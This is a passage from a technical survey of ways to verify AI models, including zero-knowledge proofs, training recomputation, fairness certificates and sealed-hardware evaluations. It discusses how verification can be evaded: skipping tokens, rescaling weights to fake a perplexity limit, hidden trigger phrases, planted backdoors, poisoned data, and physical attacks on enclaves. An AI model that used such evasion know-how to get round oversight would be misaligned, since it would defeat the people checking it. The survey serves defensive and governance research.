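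Pal and colleagues hide test questions inside the customer's request:

1. A trusted party records the model's exact scores for many short sequences of random tokens.
2. The customer inserts one of these sequences, typically three tokens long, at random places in the prompt. A setting in the request keeps the test tokens from affecting the real ones.
3. The customer encrypts the prompt in a way that lets the provider run the model without reading it.
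4. The provider returns encrypted scores for every token, and the customer compares those for the test tokens with the record.

The provider cannot tell which tokens are the test, so it has to run the right model on all of them. Pal and colleagues measured how far the scores moved under various changes, adding up the differences across all possible next tokens:

| What the provider ran | Smallest difference, Llama | Smallest difference, Qwen |
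|---|---|---|
| The right model after one further training step | 471 | 1,090 |
| A slightly compressed version | 833 | 7,223 |
| A version with 8-bit weights | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| Another model from the same family | 329,096 | 643,719 |

Honest runs of the right model differed by at most about 11 because of rounding. A cut-off of 15 to 20 separated honest from dishonest runs in every case tested, but the largest model had only 8 billion weights.

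A provider can still cheat by processing only some of the tokens. If it leaves out one token from a prompt of 100, it passes the test 97 per cent of the time but saves very little computation. If it leaves out half, it passes only about one time in eight for each token it generates. The method also needs encrypted inference, which is slow. Pal and colleagues don't report how much faster this protocol is than zero-knowledge methods. They do report that their other protocol, fingerprinting with added noise, was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method at the time for a single pass through a model with 7 billion weights. That comparison predates FlashProve.

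Token-DiFR, by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, is a statistical test that needs no encryption. A language model picks each token partly at random, so two honest runs can give different answers. The verifier therefore needs the random seed, along with the weights and the full prompt, to run a trusted copy of the model and check whether the provider's tokens are the ones the copy would have picked, allowing for small rounding differences. A customer of a closed service has only its own part of the prompt, but an auditor with confidential access could have all three.

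In the sampling method of Anchuri and colleagues, the prover opens only a few of its committed values. This cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds on Llama-2-7B, but the verifier can miss an error confined to a small part of the computation. The verifier also sees the opened values.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A FlashProve proof shows that the committed weights produce a given answer to a given request. It does not show that the weights are safe or that anyone has tested them. A model with a planted backdoor would also pass. A customer who knows only that the provider used the same weights every time cannot tell whether those are the weights covered by a published safety report.

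The evaluator can link its test results to the model that customers use by recording the provider's commitment. During the tests, it would receive the model's answers, then pick some at random, ask for proofs of them, and check the proofs against the commitment. It would then print the commitment in its report so that customers could compare it with the one their own proofs use. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) proposed a similar scheme, in which a developer proves its model's test results and users can later challenge the developer to show that an answer came from the same weights. The demonstrations used small models.

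The match has to be exact, and even slight retraining changes the commitment. The new commitment shows that something has changed but not whether the change affects safety, so the evaluator would have to repeat at least some of the tests.

The same weights can also produce different behaviour under different instructions. Providers often add a hidden system prompt to a customer's request, so a test run under one prompt may poorly predict behaviour under another. Song's design therefore commits to the hidden prompts as well as the weights.

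Razzaq also lists a possible use for regulators, who would confirm that certain hardware is serving customers and not training a new model. This bears on claim (d), but a proof of inference is weaker evidence for that claim. As Song explains for FlashProve-Next, such a proof shows that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, not which GPU carried it out. The provider could produce the record on one machine while training a model on another, so the regulator would also need a way to tie each proof to a particular chip and time.

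## Measured systems that prove how a model was trained and what it can do

A FlashProve proof shows that an answer came from a committed set of weights, but not how those weights were trained. To support claim (b), that the training data contained none of the listed pathogen sequences, the developer has to prove that the weights came from that data. To support claim (c), that the model passed an agreed test, the developer has to prove the model's score.

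Proving how a model was trained takes more work than proving how it produced an answer. Each training step begins with the same calculation as inference. *Backpropagation* then works back through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program adjusts every weight slightly. A long run repeats these steps a million times or more.

The first practical system, from 2023, handled only logistic regression, a simple statistical method with one weight for each input. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024), a summary by one of the system's designers, puts the overhead at about 4,000 times for a 4 GB dataset.

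### Proving every step

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to neural networks with a system named ZkAudit:

1. The developer commits to every record in the training data.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which training will use the records.
3. The developer trains the model and proves each step in zero knowledge, starting from random weights or a public model.
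4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. A user sends an audit question in the form of a program that reads the data and the weights. The developer runs the program and publishes the answer with a proof.

For claim (b), the program would scan the data for the listed sequences. The developer could not train on an extra file and leave it out of the commitment, because the proofs would then lead to different weights.

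Rounding causes more trouble in training than in inference because the changes to the weights are so small. Suppose the system multiplies every number by 4,096 and a step should change a weight by 0.0002. The scaled change is 0.82. Rounding down makes it 0, so the weight doesn't change, while rounding to the nearest whole number makes it 1. ZkAudit rounds to the nearest whole number and can also use a larger multiplier, though this makes proofs slower.

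Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on a small film recommender and on MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million weights. For the full-size classifier, proving one training step on one image took 47 to 328 seconds, depending on the precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. At the highest precision, proving a single training pass through their 15,557 skin photographs would take one machine 59 days. The classifiers lost less than one percentage point of accuracy compared with ordinary training.

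The researchers then priced several audits at the rates of a commercial cloud service:

| Audit | What the proof establishes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | A film's rank among the recommendations, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| Censorship, more precise | The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Copyright | None of 1,020 training images closely resembles a rights holder's image | $108 |
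| Counterfactual | How the recommendations would change if the training had been different | $8,456 |

The second audit costs 25 times as much as the first because an estimate five times as precise needs 25 times as many samples. The counterfactual audit is expensive because the developer has to prove two training runs. For the other audits, the developer must already have proved the original training. That proof cost an estimated $282 or more for an image classifier at close to full accuracy.

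ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights. It also does not protect against poisoned data. A developer could introduce a flaw by altering the training data before committing to it, then train honestly, and every proof would still be valid.

Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), is better suited to long runs in one respect, because each new proof also covers the previous one. The verifier therefore checks only the last proof, which takes about 130 milliseconds. The prover still needs 882 seconds per step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that rate, a modest run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days to prove.

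A developer may also want to prove that its training was differentially private, which nobody can confirm from the finished weights. One system for proving this took about 100 hours for a model with 41,000 weights, and the auditor had to stay online throughout.

### When the forbidden list is also secret

A proof of training shows which committed dataset produced the model, but not whose records are in it. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) considers a bank that suspects a company of training a model on stolen customer records. The bank cannot show an auditor the records without further breaching its customers' privacy. A verifier with a list of dangerous pathogen sequences might have a similar reason not to publish it.

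In Sharma's protocol, the bank commits to its records before training. The company commits to its own dataset and proves each training step. The auditor then learns whether each training record is also in the bank's set, without seeing the record. In tests on credit-card data, the protocol found every record that came from the bank and flagged no others. Proving took about 3 seconds per training step, and each membership check took 4.5 milliseconds.

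The models were only linear and logistic regressions with up to 23 inputs. The protocol also uses two commitments to the training data, one for proving the training and one for looking up records, and cannot yet guarantee that both contain the same data. A company could exploit this by training on the stolen records and submitting harmless ones for the lookup. Sharma names closing this gap as the first priority for further work. The lookup also finds only exact copies, so changing one digit in each record would probably defeat it.

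### A design for the largest runs

None of these systems comes close to proving the training of a leading model. Baker and colleagues cited an estimate that this would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a design that they expect to add only 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training. It proves random samples of the work instead of all of it:

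1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the procedure.
2. At every step, the chips hash six intermediate results from each layer, and the developer publishes the roots of the resulting Merkle trees.
3. A device on the network, ideally one that the verifier owns, separately hashes the messages that pass between machines.
4. Once this record is final, the verifier picks a step and some random entries in its results. The developer repeats the step from saved weights and proves that the entries follow from the committed procedure and match the record.

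The network device is essential because all the other evidence comes from the developer, which could otherwise commit to a consistent record of a run that never happened.

Sampling makes the proofs practical to compute but limits what they can detect. If someone has altered 1 per cent of the entries in a result, a check of 4,605 random entries will miss the change with probability 0.99 to the power of 4,605, or about 10⁻²⁰. If the change affects one entry in 10,000, the same check will miss it 63 per cent of the time.

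The design can also cap the computation used in a training run. The developer declares a maximum, each proof adds the step's computation to a running total, and no valid proof exists once the total exceeds the maximum. This would suit a rule such as the EU's AI Act, which applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The total covers only the declared run, so it provides no evidence for claim (d), that the developer carried out no other large run.

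Most of this has not been built. The strongest measurement is of the slowdown from making training exactly repeatable, which the design requires. It was 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. The proposal lists 13 open problems and gives an estimate of about three years for a working proof of concept. The riskiest problem is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with at least a million weights. Kaizen had already done this for 10 million weights in whole-number arithmetic, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has. The missing piece is presumably a proof for the floating-point arithmetic that the chips use.

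The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning (a later stage of training that rewards good answers) or training runs spread across several data centres. Leading developers rely heavily on the first two, so even a finished version of this design would leave out much of how they build their models.

### Proving a score instead of a history

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid the cost of proving the training by leaving it out. Their system, from October 2026, proves only how well the finished model does on a test:

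1. The auditor chooses a scoring formula and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor picks the test text and sends it to the developer.
4. The developer runs the committed model on the text and proves the score.

The developer sees the test text only after committing, so it cannot train the model on the test, as claim (c) requires. But the developer eventually sees the text, so the system is poorly suited to questions that contain dangerous knowledge, and the auditor needs new text for the next model.

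The formula can measure how well the model predicts the text, or the gap between its scores on two groups of texts. It can also help detect memorised data, since a model that predicts one passage unusually well may have trained on it.

Liang and colleagues report that proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, took 131 seconds. Checking took less than half a second. The developer also has to commit to the weights once, which took two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models.

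To get these times, the researchers timed each type of operation on made-up numbers in arrays of the right size, estimated some of the times from fitted curves, and added up the results according to how often each model uses each operation. They do not report proving a real model's score from start to finish. They also had the GPU to themselves, and saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when other users shared it. The figures are therefore best read as an estimate of what a complete system could achieve.

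| System | What one proof covers | Weights | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | One training step on one image | 3.5 million | up to 328 s |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10 million | 882 s |
| zkLLMPoT | One score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 s (sum of parts) |

Liang and colleagues present zkLLMPoT as a more efficient certificate of training outcomes, but the systems in the table prove different things. A ZkAudit or Kaizen proof connects a model to its training data, whereas a zkLLMPoT proof would be just as valid if the developer had stolen the weights.

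The system also relies on elliptic curves, which may be affected by the weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026. Someone who broke the curves could forge a score, but the weights would stay secret because the commitments hide them perfectly.

### A limit on perplexity

A proof of this kind looks well suited to a recent proposal for limiting AI. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become, with new safeguards before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

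*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At each position in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the values of −ln *p* are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

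OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. Perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 14 per cent a year in the second.

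Under a limit on capability, a developer would have to show that its model's perplexity is no lower than the agreed value. zkLLMPoT can prove a committed model's perplexity without revealing the weights, but this does not prove that the model could do no better, because a developer can easily make a good model score badly.

Suppose a model always gives the right token a probability of 90 per cent and one wrong token 10 per cent. Its perplexity is 1/0.9, or 1.11. The developer then halves every weight in the final layer, which halves the numbers that the model turns into probabilities. Halving these numbers takes the square root of the odds, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. The right token's probability falls to 75 per cent, and the perplexity rises to 1.33. But the model still ranks the tokens in the same order, so a user who always takes the most likely token gets the same answers, and the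 developer can restore the original model by doubling the weights.

The developer could commit to the altered weights and truthfully prove that their perplexity is 1.33. If the rules required a perplexity of at least 1.2, the model would appear to comply. The verifier could not prevent this by choosing the text after the commitment, because the trick works on any text. It could counter the trick by rescaling the probabilities to get the best possible score, but the developer might then train a copy that predicts poorly unless the text begins with a secret phrase.

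A proved score therefore shows that a model is at least as good as the score indicates, which is enough for a customer who wants a capable model or for a rule that sets a minimum. If a rule sets a maximum, a proved score above it would be conclusive evidence of a violation, but a violator has no reason to produce that proof. The violator could also prove the score of an older, weaker model without mentioning the better one.

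Perplexity has other problems as a limit even if everyone reports it honestly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own figures in reply to OpenAI and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan points out that perplexity applies to the raw model before reinforcement learning. It therefore misses much of what makes the finished model capable, and a limit on it would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

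Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this effect for models with public weights. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about half as fast as the best scores overall (52 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75). If the same held for the leading closed models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the same would hold for those models, especially if a limit left developers no other way to improve.

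*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure of progress. Perplexity captures gains from better methods, which a limit on computing alone would miss. But to use perplexity as a limit, a verifier would also need evidence that the committed weights came unaltered from an agreed training procedure, which requires checking the training history.

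### Repeating part of the training

A verifier can check a training history without a zero-knowledge proof by *recomputation*, or repeating part of the training. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues proposed that the developer save the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used between saves. The verifier starts from one snapshot, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the developer's. The scheme was meant to make faking a consistent series of snapshots take at least as much work as training the model.

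Researchers soon fooled early versions with false records that passed the check. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud responded in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) with a stronger scheme, *proof-of-training-data*, which caught all the attacks known at the time. Two of its repairs are:

- The developer commits to the random numbers behind the starting weights and the order of the data. It can then no longer search for a convenient starting point or rearrange the data to fit a false record.
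- The verifier tests whether the model briefly remembers the declared data. A model predicts text better than usual just after training on it, and the effect fades as training goes on. If the developer lists data that it did not use, this temporary improvement is missing.

The memory test is good at exposing data that the developer falsely claims to have used. It is much less useful for detecting a small amount of undeclared data, because the verifier does not know which text to test.

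Repeating segments can expose undeclared data, but only in the segments the verifier repeats. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer secretly used forbidden data in 20 of them. Repeating 10 random segments would catch this 18 per cent of the time. Repeating 100 would catch it 88 per cent of the time, but would take a tenth of the original run's compute.

Different chips round numbers differently, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance, which a forger can also exploit. Another fix is to remove these differences. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh did this by training at higher precision than necessary and recording how the original run rounded borderline values. They could then exactly reproduce the training of models with up to 117 million weights on three types of GPU.

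For larger models, exact repetition is still hard. The low slowdown that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured came from a favourable setup. Making the backward pass of one common operation repeatable slows it by 23 to 82 per cent, depending on the length of the text. If the developer splits individual layers across several chips, existing methods cut the communication speed between those chips by 64 to 89 per cent. Storage is less of an obstacle. One snapshot of a model with 405 billion weights takes about 810 GB, so 100 take about 81 TB, which is modest for a large data centre.

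Recomputation can handle much larger models than zero-knowledge proofs of training can, but it does not protect the developer's secrets. Whoever reruns a segment of training needs the weights, the data and the training code, so the developer would have to trust the verifier or the machine that reruns it.

### Certificates for a whole range of inputs

Some rules concern how a model treats inputs that nobody has tried. A *robustness* certificate guarantees that no small change to a given input, such as a slight alteration to a photograph, will change the model's answer. An individual *fairness* certificate guarantees that the model will treat people alike if they differ only in a protected characteristic. FairProof, which Yadav and colleagues presented in 2024, gives each customer a fairness certificate in zero knowledge, so a loan applicant can check it without seeing the lender's model.

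A certification program covers infinitely many inputs by calculating with ranges. If an input lies between 1 and 2, three times that input lies between 3 and 6. The program passes such ranges through every layer to find limits on the output. *Azkaban* (Baluta, 2026) points out that earlier zero-knowledge versions of these programs ignored rounding, so a valid proof could come with a false certificate.

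For example, suppose a lender's model multiplies each of three features of an applicant by 0.126, adds the results, subtracts 0.384, and approves the loan if the total is above zero. The lender wants a certificate that the model approves every applicant whose features all lie between 1 and 2.

| Calculation of the lowest possible score | Result | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact: 3 × 0.126 − 0.384 | −0.006 | No |
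| Rounded to two decimals: 3 × 0.13 − 0.38 | +0.01 | Yes, but false |
| Rounded in the safe direction: 3 × 0.12 − 0.39 | −0.03 | No |

A zero-knowledge proof of the second calculation would be valid, because the lender did carry it out as prescribed, but it would be a mistake to treat the rounded result as exact. Azkaban avoids this by ensuring that every range still contains the true value after rounding, as in the third row. As a result, it sometimes fails to issue a certificate that would have been true. For example, if the model subtracted 0.37 instead, the exact lowest score would be +0.008, but the safe calculation would give −0.01.

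Azkaban proves individual fairness up to two orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier system and handles much larger models. According to Baluta, it is the first system to certify robustness in zero knowledge. It supports standard image classifiers and similar networks.

A sound robustness certificate rules out any backdoor that works through changes within the certified range. But for the training methods that the theorem on undetectable backdoors covers, a sound and efficient certification program would fail to certify even clean models.

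### True proofs from flattering data

Other fairness rules compare groups, such as by requiring a lender to approve men and women at similar rates. The result depends on whose applications the lender includes in the reference data. Suppose a model approves men who earn more than 30,000 a year but women only if they earn more than 50,000. If everyone in the reference data earns more than 60,000, the model approves them all, and the lender can prove that the gap in approval rates is zero. Among real applicants, many of whom earn between 30,000 and 50,000, the gap could be very large.

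Someone other than the developer has to choose the reference data. Committing to the data or improving the proof system would not help, because the proof is already correct and the data are genuine. In zkLLMPoT, the auditor picks the data after the developer has committed to the model, which works if the auditor has access to realistic examples. OATH, a 2024 system by Franzese and colleagues, can also audit the model's answers to real customers, and scales to networks with tens of millions of weights.

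Individual certificates don't need a reference dataset, but what they prove depends on which characteristics they let vary. Policharla notes that income, number of dependants, age and location can together be good predictors of a person's sex and race. A lender could therefore prove that changing an applicant's recorded sex never changes the decision, even though its model uses those other details to much the same effect.

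## Tests run inside sealed hardware

A developer could let a verifier repeat part of a model's training if the work ran on a machine that nobody could look into. A *trusted execution environment*, or *enclave*, is a sealed part of a processor meant to keep its contents secret even from the computer's owner. It can produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of which program it ran and on what data.

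An enclave runs a model in the ordinary way, so it avoids the heavy overhead of FlashProve's proofs. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that, in the company's own tests, enclaves cut the output of a model with 397 billion weights by only 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, depending on the load. But the verifier has to trust the chip and its maker, which a mathematical proof does not require.

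### From the chip's key to a signed report

Before sending secrets to an enclave, each party has to confirm from a distance what the enclave is running. The process has four steps, as Trask, Messing and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals* (2026):

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
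2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. No software can read this key, including the cloud provider's, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops.
3. Each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control, from the chip's built-in firmware up to the application. These hashes are called *measurements*.
4. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys for receiving secrets. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements and the public key of this pair.

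*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) sets out three checks for a party that receives the report. The signature must match the manufacturer's certificate, the measurements must match a program the party has approved, and the report must include a random number the party has just sent. Without this number, the machine's owner could change the software and replay an old report.

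A measurement is only useful to someone who knows which program produces it. Developers can publish source code that always compiles to exactly the same file, so anyone can compile it, hash the result and compare the hash with the measurement. This doesn't work for the lowest layers of software, which Intel and AMD keep secret. Users have to trust the chip maker for those, though Trask, Messing and colleagues point out that every customer gets the same version, so a machine's owner cannot prepare a special one for a particular victim.

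A valid report also doesn't make the program safe. If the software allows remote log-ins, an administrator could change it after the chip signs the report. Enclave software therefore has to block remote log-ins and strictly limit what can leave the enclave.

### One secret model, one secret test, one score

For claim (c), that a model passed an agreed test, the developer wants to hide the weights and the evaluator wants to hide the questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that protects both:

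1. An enclave starts from a public program and publishes a signed report with its public key.
2. The developer checks the report and uploads the model, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it. The evaluator does the same with the questions and the code that marks the answers.
3. The enclave hashes the model and the test. It then runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which malicious code cannot interfere with the rest of the enclave.
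4. The test code produces a single overall result. The chip signs a statement that contains the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the result, and the enclave publishes this statement in a public log.

Nobody can later attach the score to another model or another test, because the hashes would not match. If the public program works as intended, each side learns only the score and nothing more about the other's secret.

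The log also supports claim (a), that customers receive the tested model. The developer loads the model into a new enclave, which runs it only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the customer's prompt, the model and the test score. A customer who receives a dangerous answer could take this statement to a regulator as evidence that the test was too weak.

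If a model is too large for the enclave that runs the test, another enclave can compress it first and sign a statement linking the compressed copy to the original. Schnabl and colleagues treat testing the copy as a valid approximation of testing the original, but their results give some reason for caution.

Researchers built a prototype with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without a GPU. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts in each of three tests, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic conversations. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model without an enclave on the same number of processor cores, and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

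| | Processor with enclave | Processor alone | GPU alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to a reference (maximum 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave run cost about 48 times as much as ordinary GPU serving. Schnabl and colleagues give a multiple of 21.7, but that compares the processor without the enclave ($2.61) with the GPU ($0.12). Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU. The enclave slowed the model by only 10 per cent, but it roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take 15 hours in the enclave and about 8 minutes on the GPU.

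The small differences between the two processor runs come from randomness in how the model picks its words. The gap of 7.5 percentage points between the enclave and the GPU matters more. Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to the compression and to a difference in how much text the model could take in at once. In a test of dangerous knowledge, where a low score is better, such a gap would favour the developer, because the compressed copy might pass when the full model would fail.

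### Two organisations and one enclave

Schnabl and colleagues ran both sides of their protocol themselves. In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried a similar method with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. The small public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a biology dataset for the institute's secret test. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

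Each side first provided a mock version of its model or data in the same format as the real one. A researcher used these to write the test code, which both sides read and approved. The enclave then loaded the real files, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, and would presumably need much longer if real secrets were at stake.

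In 2026, Google DeepMind let two outside organisations test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, inside an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the tests in August. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. In AVERI's test, the enclave released the model's answers in encrypted form, and AVERI's staff decrypted and marked them.

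Google also wanted to hide some of the code that runs Gemini, but hidden code could copy the prompts and send them out. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting a party black out parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would include adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not sending data over a network. For Gemini, this would have meant replacing Google's own components with public ones, which was too much work for the pilot, so AVERI accepted that some of the code remained unchecked.

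The pilot relied on Google, the company under test, in other ways too. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders cannot reproduce the exact version in use because building it requires private signing keys.

The pilot is therefore much better evidence that enclaves can prevent accidental leaks than that they can prevent cheating. It showed that a major developer will load a commercial model into an enclave alongside someone else's secret test, and that the questions can be kept out of systems where they could end up in training data by mistake. But a developer determined to cheat could have used the unchecked code to leak the prompts or change the answers. The US standards agency NIST is now working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, and the results will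 inform voluntary standards.

### Measuring inside the model

An evaluator can find some faults more easily by examining the numbers that pass between a model's layers than by reading its answers. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial of tools for examining these numbers by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs supplied through Tinfoil, where McCann-Sayles and Verma both work. The enclave slowed these measurements by 33 to 38 per cent and ordinary serving by about 5 to 7 per cent.

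The difference comes from the traffic between the processor and the GPUs. The GPUs calculate at nearly full speed in an enclave, but the machine has to encrypt every message between them and the processor. Serving software normally records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce a token and replays them with a single message. A replay would skip the code that copies out the internal numbers, so the measuring tools turn replay off, and the processor has to send each instruction separately.

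The tools slow the model much more than the enclave does. In one set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds in ordinary serving, 1.567 seconds with the tools, and 2.168 seconds with the tools in an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect to recover some of the lost time by replaying the layers that nobody is measuring.

Developers may worry that evaluators could reconstruct parts of a model from the numbers they copy out. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes a design that would give evaluators a standard set of measurements without the raw weights and limit how much data they can copy out. According to the paper, the underlying enclaves are ready for use, but the layer that would provide the measurements exists only as a design.

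### Repeating training a block at a time

Enclaves can also protect the developer's secrets during recomputation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTune, a system for customers who pay a provider to *fine-tune* (further train) a secret model on the customers' data. The training runs at close to full speed on ordinary chips, and an enclave repeats parts of it afterwards.

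AFTune divides the training into a grid, with the model's layers along one side and the training steps along the other. Suppose a model has 32 layers and the fine-tuning takes 3,000 steps. If each block covers 4 layers and 3 steps, there are 8,000 blocks. The check works as follows:

1. The provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block, and sends the customer their hashes.
2. When the training is over, the customer picks some blocks at random.
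3. For each one, an enclave on the provider's side loads the saved numbers and confirms that they match the hashes. It then repeats the block's calculations and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences.
4. The enclave tells the customer only whether the block passed.

Because neighbouring blocks share the numbers at their common edge, the provider cannot invent each block separately. The enclave never needs to hold more than one block, so it can check models much too large for its memory. The customer can check answers from the finished model in the same way.

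In this example, if the provider cheated in 1 per cent of the blocks, checking 300 of them would catch it about 95 per cent of the time. If it cheated in a single block, for instance by altering some weights between two steps, the same check would miss it 96 per cent of the time. Jin and colleagues also assume that nobody can break the enclave.

For claim (b), a regulator could also have the enclave scan the declared training data, but the scan would probably still miss a forbidden record that the developer hid in one block.

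### From one GPU to a full rack

Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Nvidia's enclaves could not span several GPUs, and Jin and colleagues designed AFTune around enclaves too small for large models. Nvidia has since added a protected mode for eight GPUs of the H100's generation, but its August 2025 release notes still listed only a single-GPU mode for the newer Blackwell generation (NVIDIA, 2025). The eight-GPU mode attests the GPUs together with the four switches that connect them, though Nvidia left the links between the GPUs unencrypted for speed.

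Blackwell servers now protect up to eight GPUs and encrypt the links between them. A service from Intel (2026) can check several Nvidia GPUs and the processor's enclave together. Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to an entire rack, which has 72 GPUs and 36 processors according to VentureBeat. Nvidia announced in 2026 that the system was going into full production.

Pour Demain's trial with GLM-5.1 suggests that a single server can hold and attest a very large model. But a leading training run uses thousands of chips. In a June 2026 talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented a way to extend enclaves across several machines. They also said that dozens of GPUs, processors and switches are hard to attest as one system because the standards have gaps and manufacturers follow them inconsistently. For now, enclaves are more realistic for testing and serving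 models than for attesting a whole training run.

### What physical access can break

Enclaves were originally a product for cloud customers who do not fully trust the company whose computers they rent. Trask, Messing and colleagues write that the company could break the guarantees only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer. Security research has shown that this is too optimistic:

- In October 2025, the researchers behind TEE.fail reported that physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment were enough to extract secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD enclaves, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations.
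- In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, showed that one brief visit to a server and $159 of parts can undermine enclaves on Intel and AMD machines, and that on Intel's TDX an attacker who also controls the machine's software can make a program with a backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one.
- Nertney and Gilson warn of relay and substitution attacks on attested systems, after which a genuine report no longer guarantees that the verifier is dealing with the right hardware.

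An outsider would find it hard to get this kind of access in a commercial cloud. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that the attacker might be a dishonest technician, someone who tampers with the hardware during delivery, or an authority that can compel the cloud company to cooperate. An AI developer being checked by a verifier often owns the machine, so it can open the case at any time without help from any of these people. It also already controls the other software on the computer.

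Such a developer could read the secret test or produce a signed pass for a model that never took the test. An evaluator who kept the machine instead could try to steal the weights. The Gemini pilot ran on Intel's TDX in Google's own cloud. Nothing suggests that Google tampered with the hardware, but after DDRop the attestation alone cannot rule it out. FlashProve does not have this weakness, because physical access to the computer does not help anyone prove a false statement.

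### Who keeps the machine

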